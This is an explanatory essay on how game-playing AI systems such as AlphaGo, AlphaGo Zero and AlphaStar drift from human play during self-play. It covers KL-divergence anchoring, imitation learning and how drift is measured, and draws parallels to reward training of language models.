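# Drift from human play in game-playing AI, and what it suggests for language models

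## Imitation, self-play and how drift is measured

Several of the best-known game-playing programs began by imitating people. The developers of AlphaGo (for the board game Go), AlphaStar (for the video game StarCraft II) and several agents for the strategy game Diplomacy first trained a neural network on records of human games. They then improved it with reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a score and adjusts its behaviour to score better. For most of this second stage, the program played against copies of itself. Its play moved away from human play during the stage, sometimes a little and sometimes a great deal, and any such movement is called drift. The older game results have become interesting again because language models now go through the same two stages, with human text in place of human games.

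### Two drivers on a narrow road

A small game can introduce the terms. Two cars meet head-on, and each driver steers left or right. If both steer to their own right, or both to their own left, they pass and score 1. Otherwise they collide and score 0. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) uses a similar example in which robots must avoid each other.

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. This game has one situation and two actions, so a policy is a pair of numbers. Behavioural cloning, often called imitation learning, trains a policy to predict what people did in recorded data. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) treats it as an ordinary classification task, with the situation as input and the human action as the label. Suppose the drivers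 in the data went right 90% of the time and left 10%. A good clone of them goes right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1. Two such clones pass each other 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

Reinforcement learning can improve on that, since it learns from the score rather than the records. In self-play, the other driver is a present or past copy of the learner. If self-play starts from the clone (the imitation prior), it pushes the policy to "always right", because right is the better reply to a driver who goes right nine times in ten. If it starts from a coin flip, it is equally likely to end at "always right" or "always left". Either policy scores a perfect 1 against a copy of itself, but among people, a driver who always goes right passes nine times in ten, and one who always goes left passes only once in ten.

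A language model is also a policy, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Developers first train it to predict human text, which is behavioural cloning on a huge scale, and then train it on reward. Lambert's lecture on this second stage, *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, gives the classic objective, which is a score from a reward model (a network that estimates how good an answer is) minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model. For newer reasoning models, developers often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer. This method, outcome-based reinforcement learning, rewards a correct or successful final result, whether or not the text resembles anything a person would write. Lambert says many of these recipes leave out the penalty.

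### Where human data enters

The simplest way to use human data is to start reinforcement learning from the clone, with nothing to keep it close to the clone afterwards. In the driving game, this is enough for the agent to learn to drive on the human side of the road. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) proved a more general result for a simple learning rule, in games where following a convention is more rewarding the more closely one's partner follows it. In these games, building observed human actions into the starting policy never shrinks the set of starting points from which learning reaches the human convention, and can enlarge it. Few real games have such a guarantee.

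Human data can also act as a continuing penalty. The designer first fixes an anchor policy τ, learned from human data. Training or search then subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows with the policy's distance from τ, scaled by a weight λ. Lerer and Peysakhovich used a closely related method with neural networks, adding an imitation loss on a small set of recorded actions throughout self-play.

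The remaining use of imitation is to model the other players. Carroll and colleagues cloned human play in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. They then trained a new agent to score well with the clone as its partner. The agent has to work well with a person but doesn't have to act like one, so it may drift far from human play and still be a good teammate.

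### The two directions of KL divergence

The usual measure of distance from an anchor is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions p and q over the same actions,

KL(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a) · ln( p(a) / q(a) ).

The calculation takes the logarithm of the ratio of p to q for each action, then averages these logarithms with p as the weights. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats. It is zero if p and q are the same and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q can change the result, so it is not a true distance.

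Take the human drivers as the anchor, at 0.9 and 0.1, and a policy that flips a coin. Then KL(policy‖anchor) is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. In the other direction, KL(anchor‖policy) is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), about 0.37. The gap between the directions becomes dramatic once a policy drops an action altogether:

| Policy (right, left) | KL(policy‖anchor) | KL(anchor‖policy) |
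|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 1, 0 | 0.105 | infinite |
| 0, 1 | 2.30 | infinite |

KL(policy‖anchor) mainly penalizes a policy for doing what people rarely do. The penalty for dropping something that people do is small, which is why "always right" scores only 0.105 nats. KL(anchor‖policy) penalizes dropping human behaviour more heavily, and becomes infinite if the policy gives that behaviour zero probability, but it penalizes inhuman behaviour only slightly. Suppose a policy brakes one time in ten, which no recorded driver ever did, and otherwise keeps the human proportions. KL(anchor‖policy) is then only 0.105 nats, while KL(policy‖anchor) is infinite.

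Researchers call these directions forward and reverse. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) explains that the names depend on which distribution stays fixed. With the anchor fixed, forward KL is KL(anchor‖policy) and reverse KL is KL(policy‖anchor). Forward KL is typically "mode-covering" (the policy spreads over everything the anchor does) and reverse KL is often "mode-seeking" (the policy may settle on one thing the anchor does), at least when the policy is not flexible enough to match the anchor exactly.

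The two-stage recipe uses both directions. Imitation minimises the forward one toward the human data, as Lambert shows, and the penalty in reinforcement learning is the reverse one. So the first stage pushes a model to cover the whole range of what people wrote, and the second lets it narrow that range with little penalty. Developers can want this narrowing. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a study of training on mathematics problems, the reverse penalty worked better, probably because the forward one kept the model's choices more varied than was useful. For games the choice may matter less. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced the piKL method in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. They note that their penalty runs in the opposite direction to the one implicit in ordinary tree search, and that they did not find the exact form critical.

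In practice, developers estimate reverse KL by sampling from the policy and averaging the difference between its log-probabilities and the anchor's, instead of summing over all possible texts or games. Errors on texts or games that the policy rarely produces therefore contribute little, a point that *FlowCPO* (2026) makes about reverse KL in general. Samples from the always-right driver contain no left turns, so the training log would show a small, steady 0.105 even though one of the two human behaviours has vanished.

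### Reward-driven drift and convention drift

When the clone in the driving game goes from choosing right with probability 0.9 to always choosing right, it scores better both with a copy of itself and with people. This is reward-driven drift, which is movement toward actions that score better than the human ones. A move to always choosing left is convention drift, because it gains nothing over always choosing right. Convention drift is movement among ways of acting that score equally well in self-play, only some of which people use.

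*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) adopts the philosopher David Lewis's definition of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem when other solutions would also have worked. Lerer and Peysakhovich observed such conventions forming in a traffic game with ten agents on a grid. Separate runs of self-play produced two incompatible conventions about which side of the road to drive on. Agents earned high rewards with the partners they had trained with and lower rewards with agents that had learned the other convention. Adding a few observations of the target group's driving to training was enough to get agents to adopt that group's side of the road.

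Convention drift does little damage in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. If self-play converges in such a game, no opponent can exploit the resulting policy, however odd it looks, and human mistakes only help it. Carroll and colleagues give a toy example in which an agent plans for a reward of 3 against a perfect opponent and gets 7 when the human errs. In their cooperative example, the agent plans for a reward of 8 with a perfect partner and gets 1, the worst possible outcome, when the human errs. They also cite agents for the cooperative card game Hanabi that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no human partner would immediately understand.

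Real systems usually show both kinds of drift at once, and KL divergence does not distinguish between them. The "always left" policy has a KL divergence of 2.30 nats from the anchor. A policy that always played a brilliant new move would have the same divergence if the anchor gave that move a one-in-ten chance.

### Four measures and their weaknesses

Move-prediction accuracy is how often a policy's most probable action is the one a human chose in held-out games. Even good imitators stay far below 100%, because people differ from one another. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) reports 55.7% for Allie, a chess model built to play like people. Jacob and colleagues reported 57.8% for their Go clone, and 29.1% and 37.8% for two Diplomacy agents trained by reinforcement learning. The metric's weakness is that it counts only the top action, so in the driving game the clone, the always-right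 driver and a driver who goes right 51% of the time all score 90%.

KL to the anchor covers the whole distribution, but the anchor is a model of people and may be a poor one. Fukushima and Puphal tested this in Hanabi, where players see their partner's cards but not their own and have to rely on hints. From the hints and the visible cards, one can compute the exact chance that a play fails if hints carry only their literal meaning. Players who share conventions fail less often than that. On plays that followed a colour hint about a *different* card, people failed 61 percentage points less often than the literal prediction. A clone of human play failed about 6 points more often than predicted, so it had lost this rare, distinctively human convention, although it matched a strong trained agent on the most common one. The clone learned from only 1,700 games, and more data might fix part of the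 problem. Still, an agent could have zero KL from such an anchor and lack the habits that distinguish people. Moving away from an anchor can also bring an agent closer to human play. Jacob and colleagues found that a clone with tree search predicted human chess and Go moves better than the clone alone.

In cooperative games, scores with human or human-like partners are closer to what matters. Carroll and colleagues found that self-play agents in Overcooked did very well with themselves but struggled to match even the plain imitation agent when paired with a held-out clone. The agent trained alongside a human model did much better. The pattern with live participants was the same but weaker. A low score could mean that the partner failed to understand a convention, or that the partner simply played worse than the agent's plan required. To control for the second possibility, Carroll and colleagues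 trained a comparison agent directly with the held-out clone, and the self-play agents scored well below that agent too. Clones are also imperfect stand-ins for people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that their play in Overcooked did not cover the range of human play.

In blind expert judgement, a skilled observer assesses play without knowing who or what produced it. This is a version of the Turing test and has the same main defect, which the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes. The test measures whether people *think* the behaviour is human. A judge can mistake an ordinary human blunder for a machine's, and can easily miss a change that appears once in fifty games.

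### Whose positions?

All of these figures depend on which positions are used for the measurement. Behavioural cloning trains a policy on positions that people reached, but in use the policy has to act in positions that it reached itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a policy that errs with probability ε on the expert's positions can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps on its own. With a 1% error rate and 50 moves, that is up to 25 mistakes, compared with an expected 0.5 if the positions had stayed human. This is a worst case, but the mechanism is ordinary. One mistake leads to a position that the training data do not cover, where another mistake is more likely.

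Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in the positions the learner reaches, and adds the answers to the training data. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied it to language models that fix software bugs, with a larger model as the expert. They measured KL(student‖teacher) on text the student had produced. With pure imitation, it fell from about 0.27 nats per token to 0.10, then gradually rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10.

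The experiment relied on a teacher that could be queried in any position. The players in a database of old games cannot be, which makes drift from human play hard to measure. Positions from human games come with a real human move to compare against, but the agent may never reach them. In the positions the agent does reach, the only available estimate of the human move is the anchor's prediction, which is least reliable there. A large KL in those positions may mean that the agent has drifted or that the anchor predicts human moves poorly.

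Training methods differ in the same way. Lerer and Peysakhovich apply their imitation loss to situations recorded from human play, even those the agent rarely reaches, whereas the penalty in language-model training applies to text the model has just generated. The Diplomacy accuracies of 29.1% and 37.8% were measured on human games, so they show that the two agents would have chosen differently from people in situations people got into, but they don't show how strange the agents' play becomes in situations the agents create.

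## AlphaGo: human games as a starting point only

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, which rules out exhaustive search. In October 2015, DeepMind's program AlphaGo became the first to beat a human professional at the full-sized game without a handicap, winning 5–0 against the European champion Fan Hui. Its developers used human games to start training, but the self-play stage did not penalise the program for departing from human play.

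### From human games to self-play

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes AlphaGo's training pipeline. The first stage was behavioural cloning on 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on KGS, an online Go server. The network took in the board and gave a probability for every legal move. On held-out positions, the best version's top choice matched the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with the previous record of 44.4%.

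The network that AlphaGo used in matches was slightly worse at predicting human moves, with an accuracy of 55.4%. To reach 57.0%, the developers had to use a larger network and average its output over eight rotated and reflected copies of the board. That took about 55 milliseconds per position instead of 5, which slowed the search so much that AlphaGo won only 5% of games against the regular version.

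The second stage began with an exact copy of the clone, which played against earlier versions of itself. These opponents were picked at random from a growing pool so that the copy would not learn to beat only its latest opponent. The reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After each game, the training rule made every move by the winner more probable and every move by the loser less probable, whether or not the move was good. Good moves appear more often on the winning side, so these errors largely averaged out over 1.28 million games. This stage took one day, while the cloning took about three weeks.

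The self-play network won more than 80% of its games against the clone. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, although Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move and the network did not look ahead. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

This is mainly reward-driven drift, as defined in the previous section, but its size is unknown because Silver and colleagues did not report how often the self-play network predicted human moves. The win rate is a poor substitute because small differences in move choice add up over a long game. Among their human-trained networks, one that predicted human moves with 54.6% accuracy won 36% of games against the match network, and one with 55.9% accuracy won 67%. A network could therefore beat the clone in four games out of five while still choosing the same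 move in most positions.

### Judging positions

To judge who was winning, AlphaGo also needed a value network, which predicts the result of a game from a position. Silver and colleagues first trained one on the human games, and it memorised them. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network could learn to recognise the game instead of judging the position. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones.

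They solved this by generating 30 million new games and using only one position from each. The clone played the opening moves up to a random point, the program made one random legal move, and the self-play network then played both sides to the end. The training and test errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. The value network therefore learned from positions with largely human-like beginnings, but its estimates of who was winning were based on how the self-play network finished the games.

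### How the search used the human network

AlphaGo combined these parts in Monte Carlo tree search, which examines possible continuations by running many simulated lines of play. At each step of a simulation, the search picks the move with the highest sum of Q, its average result so far, and a bonus u:

u(s,a) = c · P(s,a) · √(total visits to s) / (1 + visits to a).

Here s is the position, a is the move, c is a constant (5 in the match against Fan Hui) and P is the prior, the probability a policy network assigns to the move before any search. The bonus is large for moves with a high prior and few visits, and shrinks as visits accumulate. At the end of each line, AlphaGo averaged the value network's prediction with the result of a rollout, a fast game played to the end by a cruder policy, also trained on human moves. It then updated Q for every move along the line. When time ran out, it played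 the move with the most visits.

The forum post *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer* interprets the value network as estimating how likely a position is to end in a win, and the policy network as recording which moves are normal there. Both networks mattered a great deal to AlphaGo's strength. AlphaGo scored 2,890 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, but 2,077 when simple pattern-based priors replaced the policy network.

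AlphaGo played better with the clone as its prior than with the self-play network, even though the self-play network was much the stronger player. Silver and colleagues wrote that this was "presumably because humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas reinforcement learning optimises for the single best one.

The formula shows why variety would help. While several moves look equally good, the search visits them roughly in proportion to their priors. If the prior gives three moves 30% each, all three are examined seriously. If it gives one move 98%, nearly all the search goes to that move and is unlikely to reveal that it is a mistake. The self-play training rule did nothing to preserve second choices, so, as in the driving game, an action that wins slightly more often can end up with almost all the probability.

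This explanation is a conjecture. The paper reports no experiment that separates variety from other differences between the networks, such as flattening the self-play network's probabilities and testing it again. The value network, by contrast, worked better in AlphaGo when trained on the self-play network's games than when trained on the clone's. The finished program therefore drew its candidate moves from human play and much of its evaluation of them from self-play.

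In March 2016 a later version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. DeepMind later wrote that this version had larger networks and a value network trained on games that AlphaGo played using search. DeepMind did not mention a change in the source of the candidate moves, so these presumably still came from the network trained on human games.

### Move 37

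The match became famous for a move unlike human play, even though human play had supplied the candidates. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a stone on the fifth line from the edge, in a kind of position where professionals would hardly have considered it. *Learning to Play* records that commentators found a few of AlphaGo's moves in the match highly surprising, and that some called them beautiful and creative. The policy network is usually said to have given move 37 a probability of about 1 in 10,000, but that figure comes from press accounts, not from DeepMind's two *Nature* papers.

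A simplified calculation shows how a search could still choose such a move. Suppose the only two options are a familiar move with a prior close to 1 and a strange one with a prior of 0.0001. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. As long as the two moves look equal in value, roughly the first 10,000 simulations go to the familiar one. By then its bonus has shrunk and the strange move's has grown enough that the search tries the strange move. If the strange move's value turns out to be 0.1 higher, which means a five-percentage-point better chance of winning, almost all of the next 30,000 simulations go to it. After about 10,000 of these, it has more visits than the familiar move, and AlphaGo plays it.

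If the value had come back lower, the search would have returned to the familiar move at once. The human prior therefore delays an unusual move without ruling it out, and when two moves are equally good, the search favors the familiar one. This works like an implicit KL penalty for leaving human play, a connection that Jacob and colleagues later developed into piKL. The prior's influence also weakens as the search gets longer. With only 5,000 simulations in the example, the program would never have tried the unusual move.

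### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 DeepMind removed the human games altogether. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which began with random play and knew only the rules. A single network supplied both the move probabilities p and the predicted result v. For each move of self-play, the program ran 1,600 simulations and recorded the share of visits that each option received, written π. Training then minimised

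(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) · ln p(a),

plus a small term against overfitting, where z is the actual result of the game. The second part is the same loss as in behavioural cloning, with the program's own search in the role of the human expert. Search improves on the network's first guess, the network learns to guess what the search found, and the next search starts from a better guess.

AlphaGo Zero's self-trained network guided its own search very well. The developers trained it to match the spread of search visits over several moves, and they mixed random noise into the priors at the start of each self-play search so that any move might be tried. This suggests that the trouble with priors in 2016 came from the training rule, which rewarded only wins, rather than from self-play itself.

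After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. To find out how much human data would have helped, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on the KGS games and tested both networks on professional games that neither had seen.

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting who won |
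|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games, 20 blocks | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

A block is a group of layers, so the last network was about twice as deep. The human-trained player was stronger at first, but the self-taught one beat it within 24 hours. The self-taught network predicted fewer human moves correctly but was better at predicting which human would win, at least by these error figures. One sentence in the manuscript reverses the comparison on predicting winners.

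Silver and colleagues took the result as a sign that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". But the size of the gap is at least as much a sign of similarity. With some 250 legal moves to choose from, a network that had never seen a human game picked the professional's move about half the time, only 5.3 percentage points less often than a network trained only on human games. Many of the matches are probably easy moves, such as forced replies to a threat. The larger network, after much longer training, agreed with professionals slightly more often, so by this measure greater strength did not make its play less human. But network size and training length changed together, and, as with the accuracy figures for the Diplomacy agents, all the positions came from human games.

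AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and it beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. The larger AlphaGo Zero then beat Master 89–11. Master also kept the older program's handcrafted inputs and rollouts, so the match doesn't show whether starting from human games held it back.

### Human openings, found and dropped

Go players have many joseki, standard corner sequences that generations of professionals have worked out. They are a good place to look for drift because they are recognisably human. AlphaGo Zero's developers identified five common joseki that appeared during its three days of self-play, including the small avalanche.

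AlphaGo Zero moved away from some of the sequences it found. The developers also tracked which corner sequence it played most often at each stage of training. At 10 hours this was a weak sequence, and at 47 hours it was a form of the 3-3 invasion, which professionals also play often. In a 3-3 invasion, a player enters the corner at the point three lines from each edge. AlphaGo Zero later moved on to a new variation of the invasion, and by the end of training it preferred variants that professionals had not known.

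The program learned Go in an order that was only partly human. After three hours it focused greedily on capturing stones, much as beginners do, and by 19 hours it had learned the basics of life and death, influence and territory. But it learned ladders late, although these long sequences of threatened captures, which can run across the whole board, are among the first things people learn.

DeepMind applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go, in a program called AlphaZero. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) recorded how the chess network's move probabilities in selected positions, mostly openings, changed during training. They found notable differences between these changes and the history of top-level human play, but separate training runs were very similar to one another.

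That similarity helps distinguish the two kinds of drift. If AlphaZero's departures from human chess were arbitrary conventions, its runs should have differed from each other, as they did in Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic game. Their agreement suggests that most of the drift came from the game itself, although the training method could also have biased both runs in the same way.

McGrath and colleagues also trained simple linear models to predict human chess concepts, such as king safety, from the network's internal activity. For many concepts, this worked better than predicting from the raw board, so the network had computed something close to the human idea. The match was usually incomplete. Early in training, the network's evaluations depended mainly on material, meaning the pieces each side has left. King safety and mobility became important only later. The method detects correlations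 and cannot show that the network uses a concept to choose its moves.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports, from a statistical analysis, that AlphaZero's games contained features missing from human games. The researchers then picked out positions that illustrated new concepts and had four of the world's top grandmasters study them, to test whether people could understand and apply the concepts.

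### Why the drift cost nothing

Go and chess are two-player zero-sum games, and a short argument shows why odd play is harmless in them. Let p be one player's policy, q the opponent's, and z the first player's result. The value of the game is

v* = max over p of min over q of E[z | p, q],

the best average result the first player can guarantee against the most damaging reply. If a policy p* achieves this maximum, its average result against *any* opponent is at least v*, because no opponent can do worse damage than the most damaging one. Human opponents are included, whatever they expect and whatever openings they know. Two perfect players from separate training runs could also meet, each with a style foreign to the other, and each would still get its due result. The driving game offers no such guarantee.

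The guarantee covers only perfect play, which no Go program has been shown to reach. A very strong program can still have weaknesses that copies of itself never exploit, and researchers have since found some in leading Go programs. But these weaknesses come from playing badly in certain positions rather than from playing unlike a human.

AlphaGo Zero came to choose the same moves as professionals half the time, even though nothing in its training pushed it to stay near human play. This is probably because human Go is also the product of a long search for winning moves. Players kept what won over thousands of years, and a program that optimises for the same result under the same rules will arrive at many of the same moves. It differs where people were wrong, where it is wrong, or where several moves are equally good, and move-prediction accuracy doesn't distinguish between these cases. Self-play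 has a reason to rediscover human habits that help win games, but no comparable reason to rediscover habits that people share only because other people do.

### Professional Go after 2016

Human play changed too. According to *Learning to Play*, Go players tried to learn from AlphaGo's unusual moves. A 2023 study by Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim, Bas van Opheusden and Thomas Griffiths used a strong Go program to grade professional moves from 1950 onwards. They found that professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. Moves that nobody had played before also became more common, and were more often good.

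Since a program did the grading, "better" here partly means "closer to what a program would play". This matters for measuring drift because the distance between a program and human players can shrink when the humans change how they play. A copy of AlphaGo Zero frozen in 2017 would probably predict today's professional moves more accurately than the ones in its original test. Some openings that professionals now play would also be classed as departures from human play if the anchor policy were learned from the old KGS games.

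## AlphaStar: a human anchor used for exploration

AlphaGo's self-play started from human play, but nothing kept it close to human play afterwards. AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play the video game StarCraft II, kept using human data throughout reinforcement learning. Its developers wanted a strong player rather than a human-like one, but reinforcement learning found few good strategies without the human data. Researchers working on Diplomacy later anchored agents to human play so that the agents would play well with people.

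StarCraft II is a real-time war game. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), gathers resources with workers, constructs buildings that produce fighting units, and tries to destroy all the opponent's buildings. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. The version AlphaStar plays has two players and is zero-sum, so, as in Go, odd play carries no penalty in itself.

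### Why trial and error fails

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that a player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, compared with about 250 in Go. A game takes thousands of actions, and the agent learns only at the end whether it won. AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because a random game of Go still ends with a winner, which gives the program something to learn from. Two StarCraft players acting at random are unlikely even to build an army. In DeepMind's 2019 blog post *AlphaStar*, the developers saw "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge.

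A competent agent faces a similar problem whenever it could learn something new. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a policy that has learned to fight with ground units. Air units need different buildings and handling, so the agent's first clumsy attempts with them lose more often than its usual play. Reinforcement learning then makes the agent less likely to choose air units before it has learned to use them. The agent would have to produce a long and precise sequence of actions by chance to discover that they are worth having.

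Strategies that are easy to improve therefore crowd out the others, which is risky in StarCraft because no single strategy beats everything. Strategy A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. In self-play, an agent that stops using a strategy also stops practising against it, so training can cycle through the same strategies without making progress.

### Where AlphaStar used human data

The developers first trained one policy for each race by behavioural cloning on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. They then fine-tuned these policies on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. The policies were meant to be varied as well as strong, because they had to supply strategies for the rest of training.

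During reinforcement learning, each clone also served as a fixed anchor policy. A KL penalty applied whenever the agent's action probabilities differed from the clone's, so the agent was less likely to stop using an action that people often take just because it was still bad at following it up.

But a penalty on single actions can be too weak to preserve a strategy, which extends over a whole game. Suppose people choose ground units 80% of the time and air units 20%, and this depends on one early decision. An agent that chooses ground units 99% of the time has a KL divergence from people of about 0.18 nats at that decision, or 0.43 nats with the two distributions swapped. This divergence occurs only once in a game of thousands of actions, so the total penalty is small even though the agent has nearly stopped using air units.

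AlphaStar's developers represented whole strategies with a statistic called z, which summarises how one person played one recorded game. It lists the first 20 buildings and units in order (the build order), and the units, buildings, effects and upgrades that appeared in the game. The clone received z as an extra input, so it learned what a player following that plan would do next. The developers blanked out z in 10% of cases.

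In reinforcement learning, the main agents played some games with a z drawn from human records and some without one. When they had a z, they could earn extra reward for following it. One part of this reward depended on the edit distance between the agent's build order and the one in z, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Another part counted mismatches between the two lists. Each part was active only 25% of the time.

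Human play also entered training again through AlphaStar's opponents. AlphaStar trained in a "league" of current agents and frozen past copies. The main agents, which DeepMind later tested against people, learned to beat the whole league. Other agents, called exploiters, looked for weaknesses. Main exploiters played against the main agents, league exploiters played against everyone, and frozen copies of both joined the league as new opponents. Main exploiters restarted from the clone's weights every time they added a copy, and league exploiters did so with a probability of 25%. The main agents never restarted, but they kept meeting opponents that had recently started from human play.

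### Removing the human data

Vinyals and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that added the human data piece by piece to measure its contribution. The experiment used one map and only Protoss-against-Protoss games, stopped at 10¹⁰ training steps, and had main agents but no exploiters. On its Elo scale, a bot that never acts scores 0, the game's own "very easy" bot scores 418, and its "elite" bot scores 603.

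| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Cloning only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the clone | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the KL penalty and z | 1,540 |

The agent trained without human data finished below the very easy bot. More surprisingly, when human data provided only the starting point, reinforcement learning gained just 84 points over the clone, enough to win roughly six games in ten against it. Adding the KL penalty gained another 380 points.

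So the clone's knowledge was of limited use when it served only as a starting point. Most of the gain came from keeping the agent close enough to human play that it continued to try human strategies as it improved. In Go, by contrast, self-play without an anchor made AlphaGo's network much stronger than its clone. The most likely explanation is that the unanchored StarCraft agent dropped many human strategies before it had learned to use them well. Vinyals and colleagues did not report which strategies each version used, so this is an inference from playing strength.

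The choice of opponents may also have favoured the anchored agents. The ratings come from games against 17 agents trained to follow particular strategies and 40 early members of the full league. An agent that excelled at one plan could do badly against such a varied group, and all these opponents had human data in their training. In addition, z added 140 points when combined with the KL penalty, but the experiment never tested z without the penalty, where the gain might have been larger or smaller.

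Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating further, from 1,540 to 1,824. Exploiters provide new opponents and also repeatedly return to human play, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

### Replacing random exploration in Minecraft

A Minecraft project shows more clearly how an anchor helps exploration. Players in the game gather materials and craft them into tools, which let them gather better materials. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, trained a model to imitate human play from about 70,000 hours of online video. The videos didn't record which keys players pressed, so a separate model, trained on games by paid players, inferred the keys and mouse movements.

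They then used reinforcement learning to teach the agent to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, a task that usually takes a skilled person more than twenty. The agent earned rewards for each item along the way, but even the first item, a log, was hard to get. Collecting one takes 60 consecutive attack actions, so an agent with a 50% chance of attacking at each step would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

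The usual remedy for poor exploration is an entropy bonus, a reward for spreading probability over many actions. This is itself a kind of anchoring. With n possible actions and H as the policy's entropy,

KL(policy‖uniform) = ln n − H(policy),

where "uniform" is the policy that gives every action the same probability. Raising entropy therefore means moving closer to random play. Baker and colleagues replaced this bonus with a KL penalty for leaving the clone. When the agent had no reason to prefer one action over another, the penalty pushed it to do what a person would probably do, instead of pressing keys at random. AlphaStar's developers used a KL penalty and an entropy bonus together.

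Baker and colleagues wrote their penalty as

ρ · KL(anchor, policy),

with the anchor first. In the usual notation this is forward KL, which suits exploration because it discourages an agent from dropping anything people do.

An agent trained from scratch with reinforcement learning earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. An agent that started from the general clone and was trained with the penalty got as far as mining iron ore and making furnaces. The best version started from a clone with extra training on videos of the opening minutes of a game. It mined diamonds in almost 20% of attempts and made the pickaxe in 2.5%, compared with 15% and 12% for people with the same goal.

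Without the penalty, an agent trained from the same clone stalled after about 100,000 of the 1.3 million games, making only early items such as planks and crafting tables. Baker and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. While the agent was earning its first rewards for chopping wood, it was not yet being rewarded for making a pickaxe, so training for the first skill could overwrite the second. The penalty protects such skills until they start to earn rewards. Human play also includes some planning that the rewards don't teach early on. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives the example of taking a crafting table along because players will need it again.

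Forgetting may not account for the whole difference. The run without the penalty used about one-seventh of the normal learning rate, because at the full rate the agent did not learn to collect logs. Baker and colleagues suspect that the penalty also prevents destructively large changes to the policy early in training. Any sensible anchor might do this, whether or not it is based on human play. They ran each version only once, but *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) also found the penalty important for Minecraft skills, even with most of the network's weights frozen.

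Baker and colleagues made the anchor temporary because a large ρ kept the agent from pursuing reward properly, while a small one failed to protect its skills. They started ρ at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after every round of training, which halves it about every 1,400 rounds. By the end, the agent could pursue reward even if that took it far from human play. *PIRLNav* (2023) describes the same method for robot navigation, with a faster decay.

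The finished agent was better at the rewarded task but not at Minecraft in general. *GROOT* (2023) compared agents on a broad set of Minecraft tasks, and the clone trained on early-game videos outperformed the version with reinforcement learning. The paper attributes this to the exploratory play in those videos, which helped the clone with exploration tasks.

### How far AlphaStar moved

AlphaStar's full training run lasted 44 days. DeepMind tested the agents anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service, which gives players a rating similar to Elo. The clones' average rating was 3,699, higher than 84% of ranked players. After reinforcement learning, the ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. All three ratings were at Grandmaster level, the highest league, and higher than those of 99.8% of ranked players.

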